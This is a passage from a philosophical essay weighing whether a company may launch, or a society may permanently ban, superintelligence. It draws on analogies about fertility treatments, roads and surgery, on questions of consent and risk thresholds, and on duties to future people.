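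The drowning stranger already exists, so the example doesn't show that we have a similar duty to create happy people. But the point about good people seems right. If a safe superintelligence would vastly improve the future without making anyone alive worse off, banning it forever would be strange, whether or not we call it wrong.

Another argument against a duty to the far future is that its inhabitants matter less to us. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that people can't genuinely appreciate the lives of descendants a million years from now, who might be cyborgs with kinds of friendship and art that we can't imagine. He thinks that devoting ourselves to them as much as to people today would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, and he compares this to a Zen teacher who realizes that she has never cared about Zen. He doesn't think that time itself makes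 future people less important. If the whole universe froze tonight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a birthday present for tomorrow.

Even if Riedener is right, his argument doesn't affect everyone who would be born under a ban. He counts people in roughly the next couple of centuries as contemporaries. The woman who dies of cancer in 2227 is close to that limit, and her illness is familiar to us. His argument reduces the importance of settling the stars much more than the importance of curing her.

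Greaves and MacAskill's principle also gives only limited support to a launch, because it applies only when the best option violates no serious constraint, and exposing everyone alive to a substantial risk of death seems to violate a very serious one. Greaves and MacAskill consider whether long-term benefits could justify atrocities such as the Reign of Terror, and answer that there is almost always another way to achieve similar benefits. Waiting might be that other way for superintelligence, since a launch in a hundred years could secure nearly all the value of a billion-year future with a lower risk to the people alive at the time. So the principle counts against a ban that nobody can ever lift, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to launch now.

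### Risking living people's lives for possible people

On the Non-Requiring View, future happiness can't oblige anyone to launch, but it might *permit* them to. According to Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper, the value of the far future might even be great enough to justify neglecting duties to people who exist now. If it could also justify endangering them, a company might have an excuse for a launch that was very likely to kill everyone, as long as success would bring trillions of happy people into existence.

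That would be very hard to accept. Suppose a couple can have a baby only by using a fertility treatment whose fumes have a 20% chance of killing the man next door. The baby would be extremely happy. The couple clearly may not use the treatment, even if it would give them ten happy babies, or a hundred. A happy life may justify burdens that parents take on themselves, but it doesn't seem to justify killing a neighbor. Launching superintelligence would endanger 8.3 billion people, and if it failed, the possible people it was meant to benefit would never exist either.

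But superintelligence might also benefit the people it endangers. Suppose the man next door has a fatal illness, and the fumes will cure him if they don't kill him. The couple can then say the treatment is in his interest as well as theirs, without relying on the happiness of a baby who doesn't yet exist. Bostrom's surgery analogy gives a similar defense of a launch.

Whether everyone gains depends on the risk. With a 3% discount rate and no change in the quality of life, Bostrom's formula gives a risk threshold of about 30% even for a newborn with 73 years left. A launch with a 20% risk would be in everyone's interest, at least if they want longer lives. A launch with a 50% risk would be against the interests of anyone with more than about 32 years left, which is probably most people alive. A company that went ahead at that level would be risking their lives for the sake of older people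 and people not yet conceived.

The couple should ask the neighbor even when he stands to gain, and if he refuses, they should not use the treatment. Parfit thinks choices affecting future people don't infringe their autonomy, because nobody can consult them, just as a surgeon can't consult an unconscious patient. But people alive now can answer, so a company isn't excused from asking them just because the operation would probably do them good.

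If all 8.3 billion people were asked whether to accept the risk from superintelligence, they would disagree, and children are too young to answer. Governments do impose risks on people who object. For example, they build roads knowing that drivers will kill some pedestrians, including some who opposed the roads. This seems fair because the risk to each person is small and nearly everyone benefits. A one-in-a-million risk from superintelligence might be acceptable on similar grounds. But if the risk were 20%, a majority vote would hardly satisfy someone in the minority who wanted to live out her lifespan, because people who accept the danger for themselves can't waive her claim not to be killed.

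Suppose there are no children, and every adult alive freely agrees to a launch with an even chance of killing everyone. The launch would wrong none of them, and if it killed everyone, no future person would exist to complain. Most people would probably still think it mattered that humanity might end. If they are right, Frick's concern for humanity, or the value of the lives that would have followed, can count against a launch even when nobody has a complaint. Unanimous support for a permanent ban would leave a similar question open. The supporters would have no complaint about losing their own chance of a cure, but they could not give up Nora's chance for her.
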